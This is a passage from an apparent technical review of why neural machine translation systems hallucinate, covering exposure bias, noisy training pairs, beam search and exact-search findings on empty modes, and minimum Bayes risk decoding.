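The test has two limitations. First, on unfamiliar text, the distractors have an advantage because they are medical sentences, which the model was trained to produce, while the references are in a style absent from its training data. The pattern is similar on medical sources, which suggests that this advantage is not the whole explanation. Second, averaging probabilities can hide large differences in score. A single token with a probability of 0.0001 divides a sentence's probability by 10,000 but barely changes an average over hundreds of sentences.

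The mechanism leads to a prediction about beam search. With a beam of 1, an unrelated sentence has to win at the first token. A wider beam also keeps less probable openings, some of which lead into stock phrases that can catch up later. Hallucinations should therefore become more common as the beam grows, and they did:

| Training | Beam of 1 | Beam of 4 | Beam of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 28% | 35% | 37% |
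| The same, then minimum risk | 24% | 29% | 33% |
| Maximum likelihood with label smoothing | 27% | 33% | 39% |
| The same, then minimum risk | 24% | 26% | 32% |

With label smoothing, the rate rose by 12 percentage points between beams of 1 and 50, from 27% to 39%, but by only 8 points after minimum risk training. Wang and Sennrich take the smaller rise as further support for their account, but the support is weak. The figures come from 200 translations per system, so the difference between 12 and 8 points could easily be chance, and without label smoothing the rate rose by 9 points with or without minimum risk training. The overall increase with beam size is much better established. Other researchers argue that the search rule itself, rather than training, causes part of that increase.

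Increasing the beam size from 4 to 50 also lowered BLEU on unfamiliar text, from 11.2 to 9.4 with label smoothing and from 12.0 to 10.9 after minimum risk training. Researchers already knew that wide beams can make translations worse, and had linked this to outputs that are too short or that copy the source. Wang and Sennrich linked it to hallucination as well.

### How much exposure bias explains

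Two years earlier, Wu, Tan and colleagues argued in *Beyond Error Propagation in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) that researchers were overstating the problem. They distinguish exposure bias from error propagation, the accumulation of mistakes that exposure bias may cause. The usual evidence for error propagation was that the right half of a translation tends to be worse than the left half, which the system writes first.

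Wu and colleagues trained models that write from right to left. If accumulating errors were the main cause, the left half of these translations should be worse, because the model writes it last. In German-English translation the left half was still better, with a BLEU score of 9.41 against 7.83 for the right half. These scores are low because they compare half a translation with a whole reference. English-German and English-Chinese gave the same result, but in translations into Japanese the right half was better in both writing directions. Wu and colleagues attribute these results to sentence structure. English tends to put the main elements first and the modifiers after them, Japanese does the reverse, and the modifiers are harder to predict.

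In a second experiment, they gave the model the correct preceding words while it was translating, so that its own errors could not mislead it. In English-Chinese translation, this raised the score of the left half by 1.70 and that of the right half by 2.64. The larger gain in the right half, which the model writes later, shows that errors accumulate. The right half still scored lower, so something else must contribute to the gap. These gains probably exaggerate the harm done by the model's own errors, because the correct preceding words also reveal how the reference phrases things, and BLEU rewards matching that phrasing.

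Wu and colleagues used standard benchmarks and measured BLEU, not hallucinations. Their results are compatible with those of Wang and Sennrich if exposure bias does little damage on familiar text, where a wrong start is rare, and more on unfamiliar text. Wang and Sennrich conclude that the size of the problem varies widely between datasets. For language models, which generate text without a source, *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) reports some decline in quality, but the decline does not grow as the text gets longer.

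Wang, Liu and Lam demonstrated exposure bias more directly, though with an unusual model. They trained it to write two rough drafts before each translation: a word-for-word version of the source, and the same words in English order. During training the translation always followed prepared drafts, but in use the model had to rely on drafts it had written itself. BLEU on unfamiliar text fell from 13.9 without drafts to 7.9 with them. They then trained the model on all six orders of the two drafts and the translation, so that the translation often came before one or both drafts. When the model again wrote the drafts first, it scored 16.6. Depending on unreliable earlier output can do serious harm, but an ordinary system writes no drafts, so the harm there may be much smaller.

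It is harder to establish whether exposure bias causes hallucinations in ordinary systems, because minimum risk training changes more than the preceding tokens the model sees in training. It replaces a loss for each token with a score for the whole sentence. It also penalizes unrelated candidates directly, which might reduce hallucinations even if exposure bias played no part in them. A cleaner test would keep the per-token loss and feed the model some of its own tokens during training. Scheduled sampling, an older method, does roughly this, but Wang and Sennrich did not test it.

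Minimum risk training may also work for reasons its designers did not intend. *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) argues that the gains from this family of methods probably come largely from making the output distribution more peaked, so that the most probable tokens become even more probable. In *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2021), a related method did make the distribution more peaked, but BLEU rose only from 33.49 to 33.84 with a beam of 1 and from 33.88 to 34.16 with a beam of 50. Wang and Sennrich's models also became more certain, and more so for references than for distractors, which is some evidence that training did more than sharpen the distribution. But sharpening alone could produce the same pattern if reference tokens were already the model's first choice more often than distractor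 tokens were.

Minimum risk training reduced the hallucination rate from 33% to 26%, which removes only about a fifth of the hallucinations. The rest may have causes other than exposure bias, or the training may correct exposure bias only partially. The second explanation is plausible because training used only four candidates per sentence and only medical sources, for which the model seldom starts a translation with something unrelated.

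Methods with other aims achieved similar or larger reductions. Reconstruction lowered the rate by 6 points. Wang, Liu and Lam compared four methods that add artificial training examples, and all four lowered the rate from 39% to between 28% and 30%. One of them makes the preceding words less informative during training, which fits the exposure bias account. Another, which generates more varied sentences by corrupting and repairing existing ones, did slightly better. Because such different methods helped about equally, little can be inferred about the cause from their success. The experiments support the narrower conclusion that, on unfamiliar text, these models give too little weight to the source once a sentence is under way, and that exposure bias is probably one of several reasons.

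### Domain shift in later models

All of these models learned translation from scratch, mostly from fewer than two million sentence pairs. Current systems usually start from a model already trained on large amounts of varied text. The benefit of special training methods also shrinks with more data. When Wang, Liu and Lam enlarged a subtitle corpus from 200,000 to 20 million pairs, the advantage of their best method on unfamiliar text fell from 4.3 BLEU points to 0.9.

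*Salute the Classic* (2024) revisits the challenges that Koehn and Knowles listed, using Llama 2, a family of language models that Meta released in 2023. After further training on one of the five domains, the language models translated unfamiliar text better than conventional systems did, but their scores still fell sharply. On legal text, models trained on the Koran scored up to 40 BLEU points lower than models trained on law. The larger of the two models, with 13 billion parameters, did better but did not close the gap.

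The study did not count hallucinations, but its examples are much milder than those of 2017. One subtitle says that the only way to help a woman is to examine the crime scene. The model trained on medical text wrote "the scene of the accident" instead. The paper classes this as a hallucination, though most of the sentence is right. The output of the model trained on the Koran was further from the source: "If you do not, you will not be able to help her", with no mention of the crime scene. A model already trained on German and English from other sources may be less likely to produce a translation completely unrelated to the source, but a few examples cannot establish this.

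Ranathunga, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *EnSiTa*, made a broader comparison for English, Sinhala and Tamil. They measured how much the English text differed between domains and compared this with translation quality across domains. Transformers trained from scratch tended to score lower when the domains differed more (correlation −0.56). The relationship was much weaker for pretrained models.

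Specialized training can bring part of the problem back. Ranathunga and colleagues continued the training of NLLB, a multilingual translation model, on Bible verses. Using 25,000 verses instead of 1,000 lowered its score on a general test set by 7.2 points out of 100 on a character-based metric. The same increase in news or Wikipedia text did not lower the score. A language model with 4 billion parameters, already adapted for translation, lost about 3 points after specialized training, while one with 12 billion lost none. *Bridging the Linguistic Divide* (2025), a survey of language models for translation, likewise reports that training on sentence pairs can make models resemble older translation systems and generalize poorly to new domains.

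Systems still produce translations severely detached from the source when the language itself is unfamiliar. Bansal, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?*, tested commercial translators and language models on sentences about COVID-19 in 36 languages. All the systems produced usable translations for widely used languages. Hallucinations were prevalent in the language models' translations from Dinka and Kanuri, two African languages with little text online. Gemini turned a Kanuri sentence about compulsory face masks in Panama into one about the Panama Papers and tax evasion. GPT-4o translated the Nigerian Fulfulde for "since you have a fever" as "Prepare your mat, we are about to pray."

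Four evaluators also rated samples of the English output. They gave the lowest score, which covers hallucinations and other critical errors, to between 38% and 60% of Gemini's translations from Dinka, but to at most 2.4% of those from Hindi. Both samples came from the same collection of pandemic texts, so subject matter cannot explain the difference. Subject and style still seemed to matter within the weakest languages. Conversational medical sentences, such as a patient might say to a doctor, had the worst translations, and in many cases all of a system's output for that category was hallucinated.

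## Experiments that add noise to the training data

Hallucinations may also originate in training data whose sentence pairs are not translations of each other. Much parallel text comes from the web, where software finds sites that exist in two languages, matches their pages, and then matches the sentences within them. If it matches the wrong pages, or if the two versions of a page differ in content, it still produces sentence pairs. A model trained on such pairs learns to translate a source sentence into an unrelated one.

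Khayrallah and Koehn (2018), in *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation*, checked 200 German-English pairs from the unfiltered version of ParaCrawl, a large web corpus. They judged only 23% acceptable. In 41% the sentences were not translations of each other, and in another 23% at least one sentence was in the wrong language. Filtered corpora also contain many bad pairs. *Quality at a Glance* (2021), an audit of web corpora, rated 62% of the English-German pairs it sampled from the CCAligned corpus as correct, but only 36% of the English-Italian ones.

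Khayrallah and Koehn then added noise to a clean corpus. Adding an equal amount of raw ParaCrawl lowered a neural system's BLEU score from 27.2 to 17.3, but raised a statistical system's from 24.0 to 25.2. To find out which kinds of noise did the most harm, they added artificial versions of each kind separately. Target sentences copied from the source were by far the worst, lowering the neural system's score by almost 10 points when they amounted to 5% of the clean data. Unrelated pairs, made by shuffling the target sentences, lowered it by 0.7 points at 5% and 1.9 at 100%.

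Khayrallah and Koehn did not count hallucinations, so the small loss in translation quality from unrelated pairs doesn't show that such pairs are harmless. Their results suggest that the effect of noise depends on which source sentences it affects. When they added German-French pairs until about half of the target text was French, only 6.7% of the test sentences came out in French. They attribute this to the test sentences being closer in subject matter to the clean data than to the French pairs.

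### Four patterns of false pairs

Raunak and colleagues tested whether false pairs cause natural hallucinations, and whether the way the pairs repeat determines the type of hallucination. They started with 160,000 German-English pairs from TED talks and added 21,000 false pairs, about 12% of the enlarged corpus. They made four versions of this noise, one for each combination of varied or repeated sources and varied or repeated targets. They trained a Transformer on each of the four noisy corpora and another on the clean data alone.

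Each model then translated the same 21 German probe sentences, and Raunak and colleagues identified the hallucinations by hand. The models trained with repeated sources had seen each of these sentences 1,000 times, always with false targets, while the other models had never seen them.

| False pairs added | Natural hallucinations | Exact copies of a training target | Oscillatory hallucinations | BLEU on the ordinary test set |
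|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 21 | 0 | 0 | 33.65 |
| 21,000 sources, 21,000 targets | 7 of 21 | 0 | 0 | 33.75 |
| 21,000 sources, 21 targets | 9 of 21 | 8 | 1 | 33.26 |
| 21 sources, 21,000 targets | not reported | 0 | 16 | 34.03 |
| 21 pairs, 1,000 times each | not reported | not reported | not reported | 33.89 |

One probe sentence is about an unpleasant situation that "we" want to avoid in future. The model trained without noise translated it correctly. The model trained with 21 repeated targets produced a sentence about a football player who had never experienced a victory like this. The model trained with 21 repeated sources and varied targets produced output that began "the us, for example, has been in the past two decades" and then repeated part of the phrase with "the world" as its subject. The model trained on 21 repeated pairs output "that is what she said", the false translation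 it had learned. It reproduced all 21 false targets word for word.

Raunak and colleagues suggested that the patterns put different demands on the encoder and decoder, but did not test this. The training objective offers a simpler explanation. Suppose one kind of source appeared in training only with the 21 repeated targets. For such a source, the loss is lowest if the model gives each of these targets a probability of about 1/21, or 5%. A correct translation of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.8, has a probability of only about 1%. The most probable output is therefore one of the 21 repeated targets.

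If one source sentence is paired with 1,000 unrelated target sentences, the model does best by ignoring the source and predicting English sentences in general. No single sentence is then likely, and a search for the most probable output tends to produce common phrases, often repeated. This is consistent with the 16 oscillatory hallucinations.

The test score hardly changed because the test sentences came from TED talks, like the clean pairs, and few of them resembled the false pairs, which came mostly from a different corpus. The probe sentences did resemble the false pairs. Nearly all the training pairs of this kind were false, so the figure of 12% understates how noisy the training data was for such sentences. BLEU did detect the damage when it was measured against correct translations of the probe sentences, falling from 20.6 to about 13 when the sources varied and to below 1 when they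 repeated.

### Noisy models as a source of training data

Back-translation makes use of text in one language, which is much easier to find than translations. To get more data for a German-to-English system, engineers have another model translate English text into German, then train the system with the machine-made German as the source and the original English as the target. If the other model hallucinates, the German has little to do with the English, and the system trains on a mismatched pair. In distillation, a student model trains on a teacher's translations, so the teacher's hallucinations become the student's targets.

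Raunak and colleagues used their noisy English-German models to translate one million English sentences for back-translation, and their noisy German-English models to translate the 160,000 original training sources for distillation. They automatically counted a translation as a hallucination if its estimated similarity to the source was among the lowest 1% and it either repeated a four-word sequence too often or was also the output for a different source.

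| Origin of the translations | Flagged in distillation data | Flagged in back-translation data |
|---|---|---|
| Original human translations | 41 | not applicable |
| Model trained without noise | 120 | not reported |
| Varied sources, varied targets | 119 | 5,009 |
| Varied sources, repeated targets | 688 | 7,280 |
| Repeated sources, varied targets | 124 | 3 |
| Repeated pairs | 136 | 12 |

Raunak and colleagues compare the distillation figures with the 41 cases in the human translations and conclude that all the noisy models amplify hallucination. But the model trained without noise already produced 120 cases, and only the model trained with repeated targets was clearly worse than that.

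Back-translation has no noise-free model for comparison. The counts of 3 and 12 suggest that the background rate is low, so noise probably caused most of the thousands of cases in the other two rows. The true numbers may be higher, because the rule could flag at most 10,000 sentences, the lowest 1% of a million, while the model trained with repeated targets gave 176,184 outputs that it also gave for other sources. However, a recurring output is not always a hallucination. When Guerreiro and colleagues tested this sign on ordinary translations, 10 of the 47 flagged outputs were hallucinations and 18 were correct.

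The 2021 study did not train further models on the data it generated. Dankers and Raunak later trained student models on generated data for distillation, using large corpora to which they had added no noise. Counting recurring outputs in a similar way, they found that the student models produced 13.8% more detached hallucinations than models of the same size trained on the human references. This increase is much smaller than the nearly sixfold one from the noise-free model to the repeated-target model in the table.

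Distillation also removed some of the noise. In one pair from the corpus, the French source is about a product sheet for a cheese from the Hamel dairy, while the German target is about the world's most expensive cheese, made from donkey's milk. The teacher did not reproduce this target. Its translation was poor but was about the Hamel dairy, and the student's translation scored higher. Across the worst pairs in the corpus, students generally translated the sources better than either their teachers or the models trained on the human references, even though they hallucinated more overall than those models.

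### Does noise explain ordinary hallucinations?

The experiment with four patterns shows that false pairs can cause hallucinations, but it gives little evidence of how often they do. With 21 probe sentences, the difference between 9 and 7 natural hallucinations is too small to be meaningful. The contrasts in copying (8 against 0) and oscillation (16 against 0 or 1) are too large to be due to chance. The contrasts were weaker from English into German, where repeated targets led to 2 hallucinations (both copies), varied pairs led to 3, and repeated sources led to 10 oscillations.

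Real misaligned pairs also tend to share more meaning than shuffled ones. In *How to Learn in a Noisy World?*, Meng, Wu and Monz (2024) had people rate how much of the source's meaning the target conveys in misaligned pairs, on a scale from 1 to 5. Pairs from ParaCrawl averaged 3.1, while pairs made by shuffling averaged 1.2. In one ParaCrawl pair, the biggest cause of death is alcohol poisoning in the English sentence and hunting in the Dutch one. Such a pair could teach a model to mistranslate a phrase, but probably not to ignore the source altogether.

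Guerreiro and colleagues found that only 4 of 44 different fully detached translations from a model trained without added noise were exact copies of a training reference. If repeated false targets caused most detached hallucinations, most of these translations should have been copies. Many of the other 40 contained long passages that were frequent in the training data, so memorized text seems to play a part, but usually not through the copying of whole sentences that the artificial noise produced.

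Bérard, Calapodescu and Roux (2019) provide the most direct evidence about real noise, because they removed it from their training data. *Naver Labs Europe's Systems for the WMT19 Machine Translation Robustness Task* describes their French-English system for translating Reddit comments. The system translated a remark that someone seemed to have found a champion as "I've never seen videos that SEXY !!!" Most of the hallucinations were variants of the same few phrases, all of which the team traced to CommonCrawl, a web corpus that made up about 8% of the training data.

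Without filtering, the system produced 46 hallucinations on the test set. Removing training pairs in the wrong language lowered this to 29, and also removing pairs of very unequal length lowered it to 10. A third filter removed pairs for which an earlier model's attention weights looked like those of a hallucination, and no hallucinations remained. The first two filters removed 5% and 6.7% of the pairs, and the third another 0.5%. Removing so few pairs at random would hardly have stopped the last 10 hallucinations, so the content of the removed pairs must have mattered.

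This is good evidence that naturally occurring false pairs caused most of this system's hallucinations. However, the experiment covers only one language pair, and the test text was informal and full of slang, so the system may have been unusually prone to falling back on web phrases. *Findings of the First Shared Task on Machine Translation Robustness* (2019), the competition organizers' report, credits the team's cleaning with a substantial reduction in hallucination and a gain of more than 5 BLEU points. The score was highest, at 39.6, before the team applied the third filter, and fell to 38.7 when the last hallucinations disappeared.

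### Filtering and loss truncation

Filtering works less well when bad pairs resemble real translations. Meng and colleagues tested four common filters on equal numbers of good and bad pairs. The best filter classified 76% of pairs correctly when the bad pairs were shuffled sentences. When the two sentences in a bad pair shared some meaning, as in real bad pairs, all four filters did little better than guessing.

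Filters also discard useful material, which matters most for languages with little data. Removing the 20% of pairs that one filter scored lowest raised BLEU from 41.1 to 41.8 for English-French, but lowered it from 7.0 to 6.6 for English-Sinhala. Meng and colleagues instead kept every pair and trained the model on a blend of the reference and its own predictions, giving the predictions more weight as training went on. This raised BLEU to 42.3 for English-French and 7.8 for English-Sinhala, but they did not measure hallucinations.

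Loss truncation uses the model itself to identify bad training examples. Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, developed it mainly for writing headlines, where references often contain facts missing from the article. They attribute models' invented facts to the usual loss, −log P(y | x), which has no upper limit. A reference with a probability of 10⁻²⁰ contributes a loss of 46, so a model can lower its total loss considerably by making invented facts more probable. In a sample of 300 headlines, those with facts missing from the article had an average loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for the rest.

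The method first trains a model normally. It then keeps track of recent losses and skips the fraction c of examples with the highest ones. Kang and Hashimoto justify this with a bound on the total variation distance between the model's outputs and the references, which is 0 if nobody could tell them apart and 1 if they never overlap:

distance² ≤ ½ · KL + 2c + c²

KL measures how poorly the model fits the remaining examples. For headlines they set c to 0.6, which makes the last two terms add up to 1.56. The distance can never exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing at this setting, and the case for the method depends on its results.

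Crowd workers rated how much of the information in each headline was in the article. The new method averaged 3.79, compared with 3.51 for ordinary training with beam search and 3.63 for the human headlines. But the new method also sampled many headlines and picked one from the most probable tenth. The comparison did not include ordinary training with this sampling step, so truncation may account for only part of the gain.

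Raunak and colleagues suggest loss truncation as a remedy for noise in translation, but it would probably fail against the pattern that led to copying. In the example above, a false target with a probability of 1/21 has a loss of 3.0, while the correct translation has a loss of 4.5, so truncation would discard the correct translation first. It should work better when every false target is different, because the model then cannot learn to expect any of them.

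*Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) tested the effect of naturally occurring noise in summarization. It divided XSum, a collection of news articles with short summaries, into 50,000 clean examples and 150,000 noisy ones, whose summaries mention names or other entities missing from the article. With the size of the training set fixed, models trained on a larger share of noisy examples produced fewer factual entities but scored higher on ROUGE, a measure of word overlap similar to BLEU. The test references presumably contain the same kind of additions, so imitating them raises a model's ROUGE score.

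Results from cleaning summarization data vary widely. In *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation* (2024), deleting only the reference sentences with unsupported entities reduced hallucination by 26.8% on CNN articles. On XSum, dropping whole examples worked best and reduced hallucination by 3.3%. *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization* (2022) warns that filtering can make summaries less informative, and *Learning with Rejection for Abstractive Text Summarization* (2023) warns that truncation makes models copy more of the article's wording.

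Pretrained language models may tolerate random false pairs better. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) replaced up to 40% of the French references in an English-French training set with unrelated sentences. At 40%, the BLEU score of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 fell only from 51.95 to 50.37, while that of GPT-2, a much smaller and older model, fell from 5.08 to 1.84. The two results are not directly comparable, because training changed all of GPT-2's parameters but only a small set of parameters added to Llama 2.

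Another, simpler explanation for the small loss is that the false targets were random, so each was rare, and correct references remained in the majority for every kind of source. The most probable output should therefore still be the correct translation. The study did not test repeated false targets or count hallucinations, so it does not show whether language models would also learn to copy stock sentences, as the 2021 models did.

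## Exact search and sampling: what the model's probabilities favour

Several of the arguments so far depend on the mode, the output with the highest probability under a model. Beam search only approximates the mode, and a wider beam usually comes closer to it. But translations often get worse once the beam grows beyond a certain size, as Koehn and Knowles reported in 2017. Researchers call this the beam search curse.

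When a system returns a bad translation, either the search missed a more probable output (a search error) or the model gave the bad translation a higher probability than any good one (a model error). Beam search alone cannot show which error occurred, because it does not reveal whether a more probable output exists.

### Finding the mode

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, separated the two kinds of error with an exact search, which always finds the mode, the model's most probable output. The search can rule out most outputs without scoring them in full, because every token has a negative log-probability and so lowers the total. For example, if beam search has found a complete translation with a log-probability of −9, the exact search can discard any partial output that is already below −9, along with all its continuations, which can only score lower.

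The search extends the remaining partial outputs one at a time, taking each as far as possible before starting the next. When it finds a complete output that scores better than −9, that score becomes the new limit, and the search can discard more partial outputs. At each step it first tries ending the sentence, which often raises the limit early. The method is too slow for everyday translation but can be used for diagnosis.

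Stahlberg and Byrne used exact search to find the German translation that a Transformer considered most probable for each of 2,169 English news sentences. For 51.8% of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty, an end-of-sentence token with no words before it.

| Search | BLEU | Sentences where it missed the mode | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely token at each step | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
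| Beam of 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

Even with a beam of 100, beam search missed the model's most probable translation for 53.6% of the sentences. Beam search can return an empty translation only if it keeps that option at the first step, when the most likely opening words are also candidates. With a beam of 10, it never did. The system's respectable BLEU score therefore depended on search errors, a conclusion that Stahlberg and Byrne call highly unsatisfactory.

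Several designs had this problem. The mode was empty for 47.7% of sentences with a recurrent network and for 41.2% with a convolutional one, which processes neighbouring words together. A larger Transformer, which the team had tuned for a translation competition, had the best BLEU score with beam search (31.7) and the fewest empty modes (25.8%). Long sentences were affected most. With the smaller Transformer, the mode was empty for almost every source sentence of more than 40 tokens.

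### Why the empty translation wins

Suppose a correct translation has 25 tokens, each with a probability of 0.7. The probability of the whole translation is 0.7²⁵, or about 0.00013. If the model assigns a probability of 0.0002 to ending the sentence before the first word, the empty translation is more probable. A correct translation of 23 tokens, with the same probability per token, would be more probable than the empty one.

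The model in this example could still be a good one. A correct translation may get a probability of only 0.7 per token because the model also gives some probability to synonyms and other word orders. Together, the many correct translations may have nearly all the probability, even though each has less than the empty output.

*MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) gives a real example from a Chinese-English model translating a headline about a bombing that killed four people in a Thai tourist area. The model assigned the empty translation a log-probability of −7.91, or a probability of about 0.0004. The most probable 12-token translation, "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people", had a log-probability of −9.60, making it less than a fifth as likely as the empty one.

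The mode was empty for 57.7% of the sentences they tested, and again more often for long ones. The probability of the empty output fell as the source got longer, but more slowly than that of the best full translation, which shrinks with every additional token.

Forbidding the empty translation doesn't solve the problem. When Stahlberg and Byrne required outputs to be longer than a quarter of the source, the most probable translation was often between 30% and 50% of the source's length. The model's probabilities favour short outputs in general, a tendency known as length bias. Earlier researchers had blamed it on the training objective, poorly calibrated probabilities and noisy data.

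Exact search did much better when the output length was fixed. On the 48% of sentences tested this way, searching only outputs of the same length as the beam search translation scored 37.0 BLEU, the same as beam search. Searching only outputs as long as the reference scored 37.9, but this method can't be used in practice because the reference length isn't available in advance.

A common remedy is length normalization, which divides the log-probability by the number of tokens. In the example above, the correct translation averages −0.36 per token, while the empty output, which has only one token, averages −8.5. Normalization raised the score of exact search from 27.2 to 36.4 on the same sentences. Stahlberg and Byrne stress that this is still below beam search's 37.0, and conclude that normalization does not fix the underlying fault. But the remaining gap is small, and most of the drop in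 score under exact search on this text was evidently due to output length.

### Copies of the source

A year earlier, *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (Ott, Auli and colleagues, 2018) had traced part of the beam search curse to another kind of output, copies of the source sentence. In two standard training corpora, between 1.1% and 2.0% of the targets were largely copies of their sources. The paper's English-French system produced such copies for 2.6% of sentences with a beam of 1 and for 3.5% with a beam of 20.

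To check that the training data was responsible, they trained English-German models on a corpus without copies and then on versions in which they had replaced some target sentences with their source sentences. With 1% copies, BLEU fell by 3.3 points for a beam of 20. With 10%, it fell by more than half for every beam size they tested above 1. This result fits Khayrallah and Koehn's finding that copied source sentences are the most harmful kind of noise.

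The probabilities of the individual tokens explain why wide beams do worse. The English-French model gave the first word of a copy a low probability, about equal to the share of copies in the training data. After three copied tokens, the next one was almost certain. Suppose the first token of a copy has a probability of 0.01 and each of the other 24 has 0.99. The whole copy then has a probability of about 0.008, roughly 60 times that of the correct translation in the earlier example. A wide beam keeps the copy past the first word, where a narrow beam would drop it, and the copy soon becomes more probable than the correct translations.

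Ott and colleagues tested two remedies, filtering the training data and discarding finished outputs that overlap heavily with the source. Each greatly reduced the loss in quality from wide beams, and together they improved on the original model by 0.5 BLEU. On the clean corpus, quality rose as the beam got wider.

They also found that the model spreads its probability over a huge number of outputs. For the English-French system, 10,000 random samples covered only 24.9% of the total probability on average. Beam search is much more efficient at finding probable outputs, but the 200 outputs from a beam of 200 still covered only 22.4%.

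### What samples look like

If the probability is spread so widely, we may learn little about the model from its mode. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, make this the main point of their reply to Stahlberg and Byrne. ("MAP decoding" is the usual name for searching for the mode.) They argue that researchers had blamed the model and its training for faults that come at least partly from the rule for choosing an output.

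Eikema and Aziz propose judging the model by its samples instead. Sampling a translation means drawing each token at random according to its probability, so a token with a probability of 0.7 is drawn 70% of the time. They trained systems to translate in both directions between English and each of German, Nepali and Sinhala. On sentence pairs held back from training, they compared samples, beam search outputs and human references by length and by how often words and pairs of words occurred. The samples mostly resembled the references. The beam search outputs were usually too short and matched the statistics of the training data less well.

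Ott and colleagues had found the same for single words. They replaced each of ten words in the training data with one of two stand-ins, chosen at a fixed rate. Samples reproduced that rate closely, while beam search used the more common stand-in too often.

Empty translations were rare. Depending on the language pair, between 2.8% and 33.3% of the test sentences had at least one empty output among 1,000 samples, and those sentences had 1.2 on average. Even at the upper end, this is about 0.4 empty outputs per 1,000 samples.

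These figures are consistent with Stahlberg and Byrne's, because an output with a probability of 0.0002 can still be the mode. Such an output will turn up in about 18% of sets of 1,000 samples, nearly always just once. Beam search outputs were often rare too. Among 1,000 samples for a sentence from the Nepali and Sinhala test sets, the beam search translation appeared at most 8.4% of the time.

Eikema and Aziz point out that researchers had studied exposure bias only in the outputs of beam search and similar methods, which already differ from the data. A model also conditions on its own earlier tokens when sampling. If training only on correct tokens made models drift badly, the samples should have drifted too, and on familiar text they mostly did not. However, lengths and word counts are crude measures, because a set of samples could match the references on both and still contain many wrong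 translations.

Single samples were clearly worse than beam search. On English-German news, they averaged 20.5 on METEOR, a score that compares an output with a reference, against 34.9. Ott and colleagues' results also suggest that the problem lies partly in the model. Two human translations of the same English sentence into French had an average BLEU overlap of 44.5, compared with 28.6 for two samples from the model. The model spreads its probability over a wider range of outputs than human translators produce, which lowers the probability of each good translation and makes it easier for a copy or an empty output to have the highest probability.

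### Bad modes in a good model

Yoshida and colleagues go further than Eikema and Aziz and argue that even a model without any error could have a bad mode. *Making the Most of your Model* (Yoshida, 2023) illustrates this with the task of predicting the next frame on a television. Suppose one frame in 1,000 is lost and the screen goes black. If more than 1,000 pictures are equally likely to come next, a black screen is the most probable single prediction, although it is almost always wrong.

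The same reasoning gives a threshold for noise in training data. Suppose a sentence has 20 equally good translations, and a share ε of the training examples has one of 10 bad outputs instead. Each good translation then has a probability of (1 − ε)/20 and each bad output ε/10, so a bad output becomes the mode only if ε exceeds one third. For a scientific abstract that could be written in 2¹⁰⁰ equally good ways, with the same 10 bad outputs, the threshold is about 8 × 10⁻³⁰, which is lower than the noise rate of any real dataset.

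Sampling is vulnerable to the opposite kind of noise. If each word of a 100-word story has a 10% chance of being misspelled, a sample will contain ten mistakes on average, and only about one sample in 38,000 will have none. The mode would have no mistakes, because each word is more likely to be spelled correctly than not.

The argument shows that a bad mode doesn't prove that a model is bad. Real models may still have errors, and Yoshida and colleagues say explicitly that they do.

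They also computed the modes of three 7-billion-parameter language models for 1,000 instructions. LLaMA, the predecessor of Llama 2, had not been trained to follow instructions, and its mode was empty in 70.7% of cases. Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions of LLaMA trained further on complete answers, had empty modes in 16% and 7.7% of cases. Some of the non-empty modes were also bad, as LLaMA's often repeated the prompt and Guanaco's were often a piece of it.

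Most of the instructions for which LLaMA had a non-empty mode asked for a fact with a single answer. This fits the explanation, because each good answer can have more probability when there are fewer of them. These models are small by current standards, and language models usually generate text by some form of sampling, so few users would ever see such modes.

### Empty outputs and detached hallucinations

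An empty translation is not a hallucination, because it contains no unsupported content. A short translation leaves something out, but what remains may be correct, unlike the content of a detached hallucination. One example is "Four people died", the most probable four-token translation of the Thai headline.

The exact searches found a lot of omission but little sign of detachment. When the mode of Yoshida and colleagues' translation model was not empty, it was often a good translation. Yoshida and colleagues also searched for the most probable output of each length up to 12 tokens, and nearly always found fluent text that was relevant to the source when the length allowed a complete sentence. If detached hallucinations had been more probable than correct translations, this search should have found them. But the test sentences came from the news, a familiar domain for such models, and many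 real sentences need more than 12 tokens.

Empty outputs and detached hallucinations both compete with correct translations, whose probability is divided among many wordings. An empty output and a copy of the source each have one form, and a stock phrase has few. Copies and stock phrases also both have an improbable opening followed by nearly certain tokens. Eikema and Aziz cite a 2019 analysis by Eldan Cohen and Christopher Beck, who found this pattern in many of the poor translations that wide beams produce. The medical phrases in Wang and Sennrich's experiments, which became more common as the beam grew, also fit this pattern.

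Length normalization helps against empty outputs but not against copies or stock phrases, because these can be as long as a correct translation. Correct translations get even less probability when the text is unfamiliar. On the Nepali and Sinhala test sets, which differ from the training data, 1,000 samples covered less than 1% of the probability on average. An unrelated sentence then needs very little probability to become the mode.

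### Choosing the translation most like the others

Eikema and Aziz recommend minimum Bayes risk decoding, which engineers had used for speech recognition and older translation systems. The system first draws a set S of n samples s₁, …, sₙ. It then compares each candidate h with all the samples and returns the one with the highest average similarity:

ŷ = the h in S that maximizes (1/n) · Σⱼ u(h, sⱼ)

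The utility function u measures how similar two sentences are, usually with a score such as BLEU or METEOR. The other samples take the place of the human reference. Minimum risk training also uses an average loss, but to adjust the model rather than to choose an output.

Suppose a system draws five sample translations of the German sentence "Wir haben ihn gefunden". Three are acceptable, each worded differently, and the other two are both the hallucination "Do not pass it". Let u be the number of distinct words that two sentences share, divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined.

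| Candidate | "We found him" | "We have found him" | "We found the man" | "Do not pass it", twice | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We found him" | 1 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0 and 0 | 0.43 |
| "We have found him" | 0.75 | 1 | 0.33 | 0 and 0 | 0.42 |
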